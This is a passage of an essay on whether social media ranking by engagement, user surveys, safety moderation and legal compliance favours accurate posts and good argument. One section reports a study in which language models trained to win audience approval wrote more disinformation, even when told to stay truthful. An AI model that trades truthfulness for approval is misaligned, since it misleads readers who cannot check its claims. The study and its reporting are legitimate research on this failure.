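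BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and parties would rather blame an algorithm than themselves, so their accounts need independent support. Shaw's *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* provides some, using Meta's data on American users from 2017 to 2019. Whether a news outlet gained or lost engagement from the update depended largely on whether its reliability was above or below a cutoff. Unreliable articles' lead in engagement had been steady for months, then jumped when the update arrived. Shaw attributes this to people seeing more posts from like-minded users. That may not be the whole cause, because the update changed several things at once, including the points for comments. Which change did the damage matters less for judging the new objective as a whole.

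Facebook's staff also traced some of the harm to a ranking term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Unusually, this term was based on people other than the viewer, but it measured only how much they would react, so it did nothing to ensure that a correction reached the people who had seen an error.

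In early tests, reducing the downstream term for posts about health and civic issues cut the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those posts in spring 2020. A leaked Facebook note proposed extending it to all posts in countries at high risk of unrest or violence, because the classifier missed many civic posts in those countries. Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version but, according to a staff memo, would not launch it if it caused a material loss of MSI. That autumn the company cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero, after earlier lowering it from 5 points to 1.5.

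In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote civic posts. It said the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. Its spokesman Andy Stone also argued that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames the ranking for all polarization, but it doesn't explain why a Polish party would rewrite its posts.

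Removing a bad proxy didn't automatically favour better content. Facebook later demoted political content more broadly. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, studied 5.2 million posts by 40 news organisations during this period and found that the company's changes made news less visible. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Social Media Today, views of publishers that Facebook considered high quality fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less, and complaints about misinformation rose.

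### When language models write the posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to write social media posts that an audience would prefer. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pairs of posts about news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who commented on each pair and voted for one post. El and Zou trained each model on the winning posts, and in a second version also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then compared new posts with the original articles and flagged disinformation.

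| Model | Trained on | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Posts flagged as disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Nothing further | (50%) | 1.66% |
| Qwen | Winning posts | 55.4% | 3.97% |
| Qwen | Winning posts and comments | 57.5% | 4.79% |
| Llama | Nothing further | (50%) | 7.78% |
| Llama | Winning posts | 52.8% | 6.64% |
| Llama | Winning posts and comments | 52.4% | 5.53% |

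The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama, by contrast, became more popular and more accurate. El and Zou average the four percentage changes to get a rise of 71.1%, but most of that comes from Qwen's low starting rate. Averaging the rates themselves gives a rise from 4.7% of posts to 5.2%, or about 11%.

The result was more consistent when the same models wrote campaign statements for election candidates. Disinformation rose by 22 to 27% in both models, even though El and Zou had told them to stay truthful. Some of the errors were small, as when a trained model's post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 and the article said at least 78. The audience saw only the posts, so it couldn't catch this error, and neither could most people scrolling a feed.

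El and Zou checked only the sales pitches against human preferences, so we don't know how real readers would have reacted to the social media posts. Still, the Qwen result is a warning for any platform that ranks by audience reaction and lets AI models write posts. Training on approval can make a model less truthful even when no one asks it to lie, although the Llama result shows that this doesn't always happen.

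### How much false content people see

However, Budak and colleagues reviewed the research and found that exposure to false content is low on average and heavily concentrated among a few people. Around the 2016 US election, untrustworthy sites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious sites. By contrast, Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. Budak and colleagues also conclude that algorithms on average push people towards moderate content and offer extreme content mainly to those who have sought it out.

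This is good evidence against a common fear, but it doesn't show whether ranking by engagement favours honest posts. If 95% of candidate posts are honest, an engagement ranker can favour the other 5% and still show mostly honest posts. Budak and colleagues warn that engagement gives a misleading picture of what people read. Fake news sites received 2.5% of clicks in representative data, but 7.0% of clicks on links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times. Someone who chose links by how often they were publicly shared would therefore see more fake news than someone with ordinary reading habits.

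The review is also limited because most of its studies judge whole sites, few had data on what people saw inside the platforms' apps, and nearly all cover the United States and Western Europe. The studies count only falsehoods, so they leave out cases like the true but misleading enrolment figure and the treasurer's accounts that nobody saw.

Averages can also hide differences between users. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, studied Reddit's largest politics community, where people post news articles and comment on them. He used a quirk of Reddit's published code to measure how a post's position affects the number of comments it gets. Two posts swap places when one's score barely overtakes the other's, so any sudden change in comments must come from the new position. Moving from second to first place raised comments by 43.6%.

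From this and users' past comments, Moehring estimated what people would see if Reddit ranked posts by how likely each person was to comment on them. People who usually commented on articles from credible publishers would keep doing so. People who favoured less credible publishers would see, and comment on, even more of their articles. Engagement could therefore pass the correlation test for some users but fail it for others, and a platform that checked only the average might miss those failures.

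Moehring also estimated how much engagement would be lost by favouring credible publishers. A ranker that favoured them as much as possible would lose 5.0% of comments. A milder version would lose 2.0% and raise credible publishers' share of the average user's comments by 6.8 percentage points, more than half of the possible gain. The estimates come from a model of short-term behaviour and leave out publishers' reactions. But they suggest that the conflict between engagement and credibility is fairly mild, at least for this community, and that a platform could ease much of it with little loss of engagement.

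### Does retention reward quality?

The best defence of engagement ranking is that companies want people to keep coming back, and people may tire of a feed full of rubbish. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos and Facebook's two-year trial of ranking with fewer quality terms suggest that promoting quality benefits a company in the long run. People who work on ranking generally believe this, and Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms already give quality scores substantial weight. That weighting may explain why some experiments found more untrustworthy content in chronological feeds than in ranked ones.

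It matters which kinds of quality keep users on the platform, though. In Facebook's experiment, the largest effects came from removing the penalties on clickbait and on ad farms, pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. Users can tell when a headline has tricked them or a page is nothing but ads, but they can't as readily spot a false claim in a post, such as that heating costs doubled when they rose by 8%. If they enjoy a false post and never see it corrected, it gives them no reason to leave.

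Retention can also favour changes that make debate worse. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) ranking change increased the number of daily users in 2018, while staff were warning that it rewarded outrage. By early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that MSI no longer helped to increase visits, but that doesn't mean bad arguments were driving users away. The aim of retaining users can justify removing things that annoy them. Nobody has shown that it also favours accuracy where readers can't check a claim, or debates in which each side answers the other.

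### Asking users instead

If behaviour is a poor record of what people want, a platform can ask them. It shows a small random sample of users a question about a post, such as "Is this worth your time?", and trains a model to predict everyone else's answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used such surveys. Random sampling has an advantage over likes and replies because a few very active users can't dominate the results and authors can't easily get themselves selected.

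In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by whether it predicted users would call a post "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. When its ranking also took into account taps on the small X that hides a post, users were 4.3% more likely to say that posts led to useful political discussions, and inflammatory viral posts fell by 8 to 10%. These results come from the company's internal documents, but the tests are about as close as any platform has come to checking a proxy against the quality of discussion.

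The predictions are weak, however. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Suppose the answers correlate with accuracy at 0.3 (an invented figure), and the predictions are related to accuracy only through the answers. The predictions then correlate with accuracy at 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the top 1% of posts ranked by prediction would be only 0.16 standard deviations more accurate than average. This would still be better than ranking by a measure whose correlation with accuracy is slightly below zero.

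Survey results also depend heavily on what users are asked. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched other measures of misinformation. That is a sensible way to choose a question, but it means the platform decides what counts as good before it asks users.

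Milli and colleagues built a hypothetical feed for each participant by taking about twenty of their tweets and keeping the ten they most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the one Twitter chose. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing tweets by political opponents and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. If a town ranked its school debate this way, the feed might be calmer, but each side would mainly hear its own case.

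The experiment put survey-based ranking at a disadvantage, because the engagement ranker had supplied half of the available tweets. Users might welcome courteous tweets from political opponents if the pool contained any. Other work also suggests that people don't always prefer their own group. Agan and colleagues, whose results Milli and colleagues discuss, found that on Facebook, ranking by stated preference showed people less from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. People may favor their own political side more deliberately than they favor their own racial or religious group.

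Changing how the survey ranking broke ties removed most of the problem. Many tweets tied because participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent. Milli and colleagues first broke ties at random. When they favoured the less hostile tweet instead, hostility fell sharply and people saw no more from their own side than in the other feeds. This version depends on the researchers' judgment that hostility is bad, as well as on users' wishes.

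Another option is to let people choose the values their whole feed promotes. When participants did this in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), the resulting order had no correlation with the engagement order. This suggests that ranking for engagement doesn't reflect what people choose when they stop to think. It doesn't show that the chosen feeds were more accurate, and Epstein worries that such feeds could become echo chambers.

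People seem to care about more than single posts. When young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) described an ideal feed, they weighed the balance and diversity of views across it. A question attached to one post can't measure that or cover posts the ranker left out. The 8,000 people who saw the false heating claim but not the treasurer's accounts might all say the claim was worth their time.

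## Whether safety tracks truth and good argument

A feed with few harmful posts can still be full of falsehoods and bad arguments, because most safety rules don't address either. Safety matters to public debate mainly because threats and abuse can drive people out of it. Whether moderation helps a debate depends on what the platform counts as harmful and how often it removes the wrong posts.

### What a safety team minimises

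Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, judges its safety work mainly by prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that staff estimate it by sampling views and labelling each viewed post as violating or not. If 20 of 10,000 sampled views show banned nudity, the prevalence of nudity is 0.2%. Some violations, such as terrorist propaganda, are so rare that the sample gives only an upper limit on their prevalence.

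Prevalence is a rough proxy even for safety, because it counts every view of violating content equally. Counting views still makes more sense than counting posts, since a post that nobody sees does little harm. But a death threat in a comment that only its target reads adds one view, while a mildly obscene joke that 10,000 people see adds 10,000. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) gave a fuller formula, in which total impact is the number of views of violating content multiplied by the impact of each view. Prevalence leaves out the impact of each view because it is much harder to gauge than the number of views.

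Prevalence can also fall without anyone becoming safer. If the platform adds 10,000 views of harmless posts to the 10,000 views in the example, prevalence halves to 0.1%, although violating posts still get 20 views. Prevalence also falls if the platform drops a rule, because some views that used to count as violations no longer do.

Prevalence doesn't measure wrongful removals, so Meta now also reports precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Staff estimate it by checking a sample of removed posts, according to Meta's *Precision*. At the end of June 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta counts a removal as correct if the post broke one of its rules, even if the rule bans a true claim.

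### Setting the threshold

A classifier gives each post a score, and the platform decides how high the score must be before it acts. Suppose that 5,000 of a million posts break the rules, and that at the chosen threshold the classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then flags 4,500 posts correctly and 9,950 wrongly, so only 31% of its flags are right. Most flags are wrong because posts that follow the rules outnumber those that break them by 199 to 1.

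The platform can raise the threshold, but then it misses more violations. The second row of this table uses invented error rates for a stricter setting.

| Threshold | Violating posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 4,500 (90%) | 9,950 (1%) | 31% |
| Higher | 3,000 (60%) | about 500 (0.05%) | 86% |

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the score is an accurate probability *p* that a post breaks the rules, the platform should remove the post when:

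*p* × harm of leaving up a violating post > (1 − *p*) × harm of removing a harmless one

If the platform thinks that missing a death threat is ten times as bad as removing a harmless post, it should remove any post with more than a 1/11 (about 9%) chance of being a threat. If it thinks that wrongly removing a supposed insult is three times as bad as missing a real one, it should remove a post only when the chance that it is an insult is above 75%. Data can't settle these ratios, so people at the company have to choose them, as they choose the weights in a value model.

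Platforms often demote posts that fall short of the threshold for removal. Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, explained in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that the company removed posts when it was confident they were hate speech and reduced the reach of those that might break the rules. The demoted posts are therefore the ones the platform is less sure about. If posts are accurately scored as 60% likely to break a rule, four in ten of them break none.

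Platforms also demote posts that obey the rules but come close to breaking them. In a 2018 passage quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content as it nears the line, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. His remedy was to reduce a post's reach more as it got closer to the line. That counteracts a known fault of engagement ranking, but it penalises speech that the platform allows.

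### Rude truths and polite falsehoods

Many classifiers score toxicity. Detoxify, a widely available one, predicts what share of human raters would call a comment toxic. The raters were told that a toxic comment is "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is somewhat likely to make someone leave a discussion (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025, *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*). This definition doesn't include truth. In the debate about closing a school, a comment that gave the correct enrolment figure but sneered at the parents would probably score high, while the false claim that heating costs had doubled would score close to zero. Ranking the debate by low toxicity would therefore put the false claim above the correct figure.

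People reporting abuse face a similar problem, because they often have to repeat what someone said to them. Rosen acknowledged that a lower threshold for removing hate speech would harm people who describe or condemn it. On one neighbourhood-based platform, both moderation models and human users disproportionately flagged people's descriptions of racism they had experienced.

Classifiers also make more mistakes about some groups' language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets labelled tweets in African American English offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. Part of the problem comes from the people who label the training data. When Sap's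 team told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Classifiers can also wrongly treat identity terms as signs of toxicity if those terms appear mostly in abusive training examples.

An average can hide this bias. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 900 in standard English and 100 in a minority dialect. If 94% of the standard English posts and 64% of the dialect posts broke the rules, overall precision is (846 + 64) / 1,000 = 91%, the same as Facebook's. But a removal in the minority dialect is six times as likely to be a mistake (36% compared with 6%).

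### Language models as moderators

Language models can do some moderation better than older systems. In one test, the newest models were better than both Meta's existing software and its human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta also credits language models with reducing nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

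Detecting celebrity impersonation is a good task for a model because there is a correct answer about whether the celebrity is behind the account. Slurs are harder because members of a group sometimes reclaim them and use them among themselves as a joke or a mark of belonging. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) concludes that automated moderation fails to capture the range of community attitudes towards such language. If members of the group disagree about a word, even a better model can't find one correct answer, so the platform has to decide whose view counts.

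Using language models both to enforce the rules and to measure the prevalence of violating posts could leave some violations uncounted. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. Suppose the models that enforce the rules miss 100 violating posts because they don't recognise a new coded insult. If the models that measure prevalence miss them too, the platform will leave those posts out of its reported figure. Human checks on a random part of the sample would reduce this risk.

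### The COVID-19 origin case

In 2021 Facebook used a safety rule to remove one side of an unsettled scientific question. On 8 February, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, it began removing claims that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a post that the company kept updating, listed the claim as "debunked", alongside the claims that vaccines cause autism and that catching the disease is safer than getting the vaccine. Facebook warned that it might remove groups, pages and accounts that kept sharing such claims.

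On 26 May, 107 days later, Facebook stopped removing the claim because of "ongoing investigations" into the virus's origin. The change came as President Joe Biden announced that he had ordered aides to find out where the virus came from, including whether a laboratory accident was possible (Cyprus Mail, 2021).

The pandemic's origin is still unsettled. An expert group concluded that the available evidence points towards a spillover from animals, but the WHO's head said that every hypothesis, including a laboratory leak, had to remain under consideration (WHO, 2025). China had not shared data the organisation had requested. *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) reports that the release of Anthony Fauci's pandemic diaries in July 2026 revived the argument.

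As worded, Facebook's ban covered the claim that people made the virus, but not the theory that a natural virus escaped from a laboratory. The banned claim may well be false, but by removing it, Facebook decided the question for its users while the evidence was still coming in, which is what Mill called assuming infallibility. Facebook could have labelled and demoted the claim instead, as it did with other COVID-19 claims that its fact-checkers rated false.

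Facebook also had less reason to remove the claim about the virus's origin than others on its list. Someone who thinks the vaccine is more dangerous than the disease may go without it and die. A belief about the virus's origin has no such direct effect, although it might increase hostility towards Chinese people. If Facebook had removed only claims that were clearly false and likely to lead directly to physical harm, it could have kept the vaccine claims on its list and let people debate the origin.

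### What happens when toxic posts disappear

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested the effects of hiding toxic posts, without help from the platforms. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. For two weeks the extension only recorded what they did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks, for a randomly chosen 391 of them, it also hid every post, comment and reply with a Detoxify toxicity score above 0.3. Hiding an item usually took less than half a second and left no obvious gap. The extension hid 7% of the text items these participants would otherwise have seen.

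| Outcome | Effect of hiding toxic posts |
|---|---|
| Average toxicity of what participants saw | −73% |
| Time on Facebook | −9.2% (1.3 minutes a day) |
| Ads seen on Facebook | −27% |
| Ads seen on Twitter | −6% |
| Time on 38 other websites | +22% (1.8 minutes a day) |
| Toxicity of participants' own Facebook posts and comments | −30% |
| Toxicity of participants' own Twitter posts and comments | −25% |

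A platform that hides toxic posts may lose advertising money, and its users shift some of their time to rivals such as Reddit. This gives platforms a reason to do less about toxicity than would be good for their users.

Less time on a platform doesn't prove that users were worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. The results also suggested that they would want more money to read a hateful post again than a similar neutral one. Profanity had no such effect, and people found a profane post more entertaining than a milder version. A filter that treats swearing and hatred alike may therefore remove posts that people enjoy along with posts they would rather avoid.

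The fall in the toxicity of participants' own posts is the most important result for public debate. The extension never hid what participants wrote, so their behaviour must have changed. They may have learned better manners or just had fewer insults to answer. Either way, the discussion became less hostile, and hiding one person's toxic post could make other people's posts milder.

A larger experiment in India suggests that turning off personalised ranking is a poor substitute. In an experiment with 8 million users, Kalra (2025) replaced the ranking on a TikTok-like platform with random posts. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27% and use of the platform fell by 35%, but users shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts. Some people evidently still want such material when their feed is less targeted.

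Neither experiment shows whether people became better informed or gave better reasons. Beknazar-Yuzbashev's team ran its experiment only on desktop computers. It also hid posts without telling their authors, so its results don't show how authors would respond if a platform openly adopted the same rule.

### Meta's retreat in 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow "more speech" and make "fewer mistakes". It kept looking for the most serious and illegal content but scaled back its automatic searches for less severe violations. It also replaced fact-checking in the United States with notes written by users. Joel Kaplan, its head of global policy, estimated that one or two in every ten removals had been mistakes.

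Meta also changed its rules to allow users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). The company deleted its statement that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion".

By mid-2025 Meta had cut its weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Its first worldwide precision figures, for the third quarter, were just over 90% for Facebook and 87% for Instagram, hardly better than Kaplan's estimate of 80 to 90%. Mistakes could fall that much with so little gain in precision if Meta reduced them mostly by removing less. Suppose it used to remove 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, and now removes 375, about 37 of them wrongly. Mistakes have fallen by 75%, but precision has risen only from 85%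 to 90%.

Those mistakes still affect many people. Meta counted more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or less than 0.1% of all content posted, according to Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*.

It is harder to tell whether users saw more harmful content. Meta says the prevalence of most kinds of violation stayed about the same. SMEX, a digital rights group, objects that the new rules changed what counts as a violation, so the figures probably don't reflect what is happening on the platforms. For example, if the rules now allow a slur against gay people, views of it no longer count toward prevalence.

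Violent and graphic content is an exception. Its share of Facebook views rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in early 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 0.20–0.21%, about three times the starting level. Meta changed its reviewers' training during this period, which affects how they label posts, and it attributes the latest rise to real-world events. Gruesome footage of a war or a shooting can also be the best evidence of what happened, so more of it in the feed doesn't necessarily harm public knowledge.

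AFP's *Watchdog* (2026) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. According to Social Media Today, violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600 and hateful comments from 6,900 to 30,000. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased in 2025.

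These are counts, and the total number of comments may also have grown. The Jerusalem Post reported that an Anti-Defamation League study of 30 Jewish members of Congress found increases in both hateful and non-hateful comments from early February 2025. But growth alone would explain the rise in threats only if comments had more than quadrupled, with about 6.5 million of the 8 million coming after the change. That seems unlikely. Donald Trump's return to office in January could also have made the comments angrier, and without a comparison group, the study can't separate that effect from the effect of Meta's change.

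Meta's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because a few thousand threats would barely change an average over all the views on Facebook but could still persuade a politician to resign or keep quiet.

### Safety as a condition of debate

The best argument for safety rules is that abuse also silences people. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Zuckerberg made this argument in 2019, when he said Meta's rules against harassment protected speech by keeping users from being frightened into silence. Suppose the parent who explained what a longer bus ride would mean for a disabled child gets threats and deletes the post. The remaining posts might all be accurate and polite, but the town has lost the contribution that would be hardest to replace. Under the deliberative ideal of Habermas and Cohen, a discussion that people are too scared to join can't make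 a decision legitimate.

The evidence that this happens on Meta's platforms is suggestive. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) describes a survey of 7,000 users, mostly women and LGBTQ people, after the policy change. Of these, 77% felt less safe expressing themselves freely, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. But the groups behind the survey opposed the change, and people who feel less safe may not post less. In the toxicity-hiding experiment, participants did not become more active overall when insults disappeared, as they might have if toxicity had been holding them back. However, they were heavy users who had stayed on social media despite the insults, so the sample excluded anyone whom abuse had already driven away.

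The philosopher Jeffrey Howard goes further in *The Ethics of Social Media* (2024), arguing that platforms have a moral duty to moderate. He gives two main reasons. People and companies ought to protect others from serious harm when they can do so without an unreasonable burden, and a platform can often do this by removing or demoting a dangerous post. A platform that hosts and spreads wrongful speech can also become complicit in the wrong, much like someone who knowingly prints copies of a threat for its author.

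Mill's point that judgements of harm are also fallible counts against a duty to remove opinions, but it is a much weaker objection to removing a death threat, because a moderator can recognise a threat without deciding who is right about the school. Howard's condition of reasonable cost also limits the duty. In the earlier example, a platform that removed everything flagged at the lower threshold would silence more than two innocent authors for every guilty one.

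More moderation is not always better for the people it is supposed to protect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes and pointed to reports of heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. Many of the same users therefore lost posts under Meta's old system, and the new one allowed more abuse against them.

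### Safety as a constraint and as a goal

As a ranking goal, safety fails the tests of correlation, selection and adaptation. A platform that ranked posts by safety alone would put birthday greetings above almost every post about the school. Nearly all posts obey the rules, so the score would mostly sort harmless posts by blandness. There is no reason to expect that order to track accuracy, and it would tend to push down conflict even when conflict was the point of the debate. Authors could also adapt easily, since it takes little effort to state a falsehood politely.

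Safety doesn't have to correlate as closely with truth and good argument when it is only a constraint on another objective. The posts it removes must be worse on average than the ones that replace them. This is clearly true of spam and death threats, but doubtful for harsh language.

A constraint can also greatly improve selection. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, 100 pieces of outrage bait filled the top 1% by engagement, with an average quality of −1 standard deviation. If they all break a rule and a filter catches 90 of them, the 90 most engaging ordinary posts take their places, and the average quality of the top 1% rises to about +1.1. Removing less than 1% of all posts has this large an effect because engagement ranking had put the worst posts at the top.

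A safety constraint works against bait only while the bait breaks the rules. Authors can rewrite it to stay just within them, where Zuckerberg said engagement was highest, and demoting borderline posts only gives authors a new threshold to stay just under. The constraint therefore passes the adaptation test only if the platform keeps checking new posts and updating its rules and classifiers.

Coverage is where narrow safety rules can help most and broad ones can do the most harm. Rules against threats help keep people in the discussion, which scoring individual posts cannot do. But FIRE, an American free-speech group, warns that users who think a platform censors their side may leave for one where nearly everyone agrees with them. Prevalence doesn't measure how many people leave because of threats or perceived censorship. To find out whether its rules keep a debate open, a platform would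 have to track who stops posting after receiving abuse and who stops after having a post removed, and compare the numbers across dialects and political sides.

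## Whether legal compliance protects public debate

Obeying the law only partly protects public debate. Laws against threats and fraud remove some posts that damage it, but most falsehoods and bad arguments are legal, and fear of penalties can lead a platform to remove lawful posts that people need to see. Some laws also give users and researchers rights that platforms might not grant on their own, and these rights may do more for debate than the rules on removal.

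### The price of a mistake

A company with a compliance objective tries to keep down fines, damages and lawyers' fees. Suppose that leaving up an illegal post costs a platform 100, and removing a lawful one costs it 1, mostly in annoyed users. If *p* is the probability that a post is illegal, removing it saves money when:

*p* × 100 > (1 − *p*) × 1

This holds whenever *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%. The formula is the same as for safety thresholds, except that it uses the company's losses instead of the public's.

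If a platform loses 100 for each illegal post it leaves up and 1 for each lawful post it removes, it can save money by removing posts that are probably lawful. For 1,000 posts that each have a 2% chance of being illegal, leaving them all up costs 20 × 100 = 2,000 on average, while removing them all costs 980. The cheaper choice removes about 980 lawful posts along with about 20 illegal ones.

The platform could ask a lawyer to check each post first. But removal costs an average of only 0.98 per post, so even a lawyer who never made a mistake would have to charge less than that to be worth hiring. The next table shows what happens as wrongful removals become more expensive while the cost of leaving up an illegal post stays at 100.

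| Cost of removing a lawful post | Remove if the chance of illegality is above | Most the platform would pay to check any post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 9% | 9 |
| 50 | 33% | 33 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 |

When wrongful removals are cheap, the platform removes more and also has little reason to find out whether a post is legal.

The American legal scholar Jack Balkin calls this problem collateral censorship, in which the state makes one party liable for what another says and the liable party blocks the speech to protect itself. A newspaper has reasons to defend its own reporters' work, but a platform gains almost nothing from any one user's post, so it has little reason to defend it.

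Suppose a resident writes that the chair of the town council took money from a developer who wants the school's land. The post may be defamatory if the claim is false, but if it is true, this may be the most important post in the debate. The platform doesn't know which, and it learns from a letter by the chair's lawyer only that a lawsuit has become more likely. A compliance objective therefore gives people with lawyers some control over what others can say about them. It does badly on the adaptation test because people can learn to use legal complaints against posts they dislike.

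Compliance also does badly on correlation and selection. The false claim about heating costs is legal, so the platform leaves it up. Nearly all the other posts are legal too, and ranking them by legal risk would mainly demote accusations against people who can afford to sue.

The ratio of 100 to 1 is invented, and real ratios vary greatly between countries. In the United States, platforms face almost no legal penalty for leaving up most illegal posts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. *I Built This Algo Brick by Brick* (Kazaryan, 2025), which defends this protection, cites *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), in which a court held that AOL wasn't liable for a user's posts even after AOL learned that they were false. The court feared that liability would push platforms to restrict lawful but controversial speech. But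 immunity also has victims. Kenneth Zeran received death threats because the posts, which he had nothing to do with, gave his phone number in advertisements for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing.

### European and British rules

Under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022), a platform is generally not liable for an illegal post until it knows about the post, and must then act quickly. A complaint establishes that knowledge only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Deciding whether an accusation of bribery is illegal would usually require such an examination, so a platform that relies on this clause can often leave the resident's post up.

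The Act also has several rules on ranking. The last two in this table apply only to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Rule | What a platform must do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons (Article 17) | Tell users why it removed or demoted a post as illegal or against its terms | Rank a post last, with no explanation, because few people seem likely to react to it |
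| Ranking parameters (Article 27) | Explain in plain language which criteria matter most and why | Choose engagement as the main criterion |
| Feed without profiling (Article 38) | Offer a version that doesn't use personal data to predict what each user will like or do | Rank that version by overall popularity |
| Risk assessment (Articles 34 and 35) | Assess harm to civic discourse, elections and free expression at least once a year, and take reasonable steps to reduce it | Choose its own way of measuring that harm |

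None of these rules requires a platform to rank accurate posts or good arguments higher. If the ranker places the treasurer's accounts very low because it predicts few replies, the treasurer isn't entitled to a statement of reasons.

The UK's Online Safety Act (2023) requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Platforms must treat a post as illegal if they have "reasonable grounds to infer" that it is, a much lower standard than a criminal court uses. They must also have particular regard to freedom of expression. The largest services must take account of the importance of political content when moderating it, and apply the same rules to a wide range of political opinions. Those duties come closer to protecting debate, but Ofcom left them for the last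 phase of its rollout.

The British Act also made it an offence to send a message knowing it is false and intending to cause non-trivial harm. The person who made the heating claim believed it, so they wouldn't have committed this offence. This limit on criminal law is sensible, but it means that compliance does nothing about honest mistakes.

### American rules and *Moody v. NetChoice*

Platforms in the United States usually risk little by leaving a post up, but the Take It Down Act (2025) is an exception. It covers sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI fakes. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request or face penalties from the Federal Trade Commission. The Act also protects them from liability if they remove a lawful image in good faith, and it doesn't require them to let the person who posted it appeal.

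A platform then loses almost nothing by removing a lawful post, so even a slight chance that a post is unlawful is enough reason to remove it. This is defensible when the image really is intimate, because every extra hour online hurts the victim and such images rarely contribute to public debate. But false requests are a danger. A politician could claim that the Act covers an embarrassing but lawful picture, and the platform would have little time or reason to check.

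Any American law that told platforms how to rank political speech would face First Amendment objections. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws that Florida and Texas had passed because conservatives thought platforms were suppressing their views. According to *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, a paper from the free-market think tank R Street, Texas required removals to be viewpoint-neutral. Florida barred platforms from taking down posts by politicians and candidates, even when the posts broke platform rules.

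The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws might apply to. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that when Facebook and YouTube choose and order the posts in their feeds, "they are making expressive choices". The First Amendment protects those choices, so platforms may favour accurate posts, but the government would find it very hard to make them do so.

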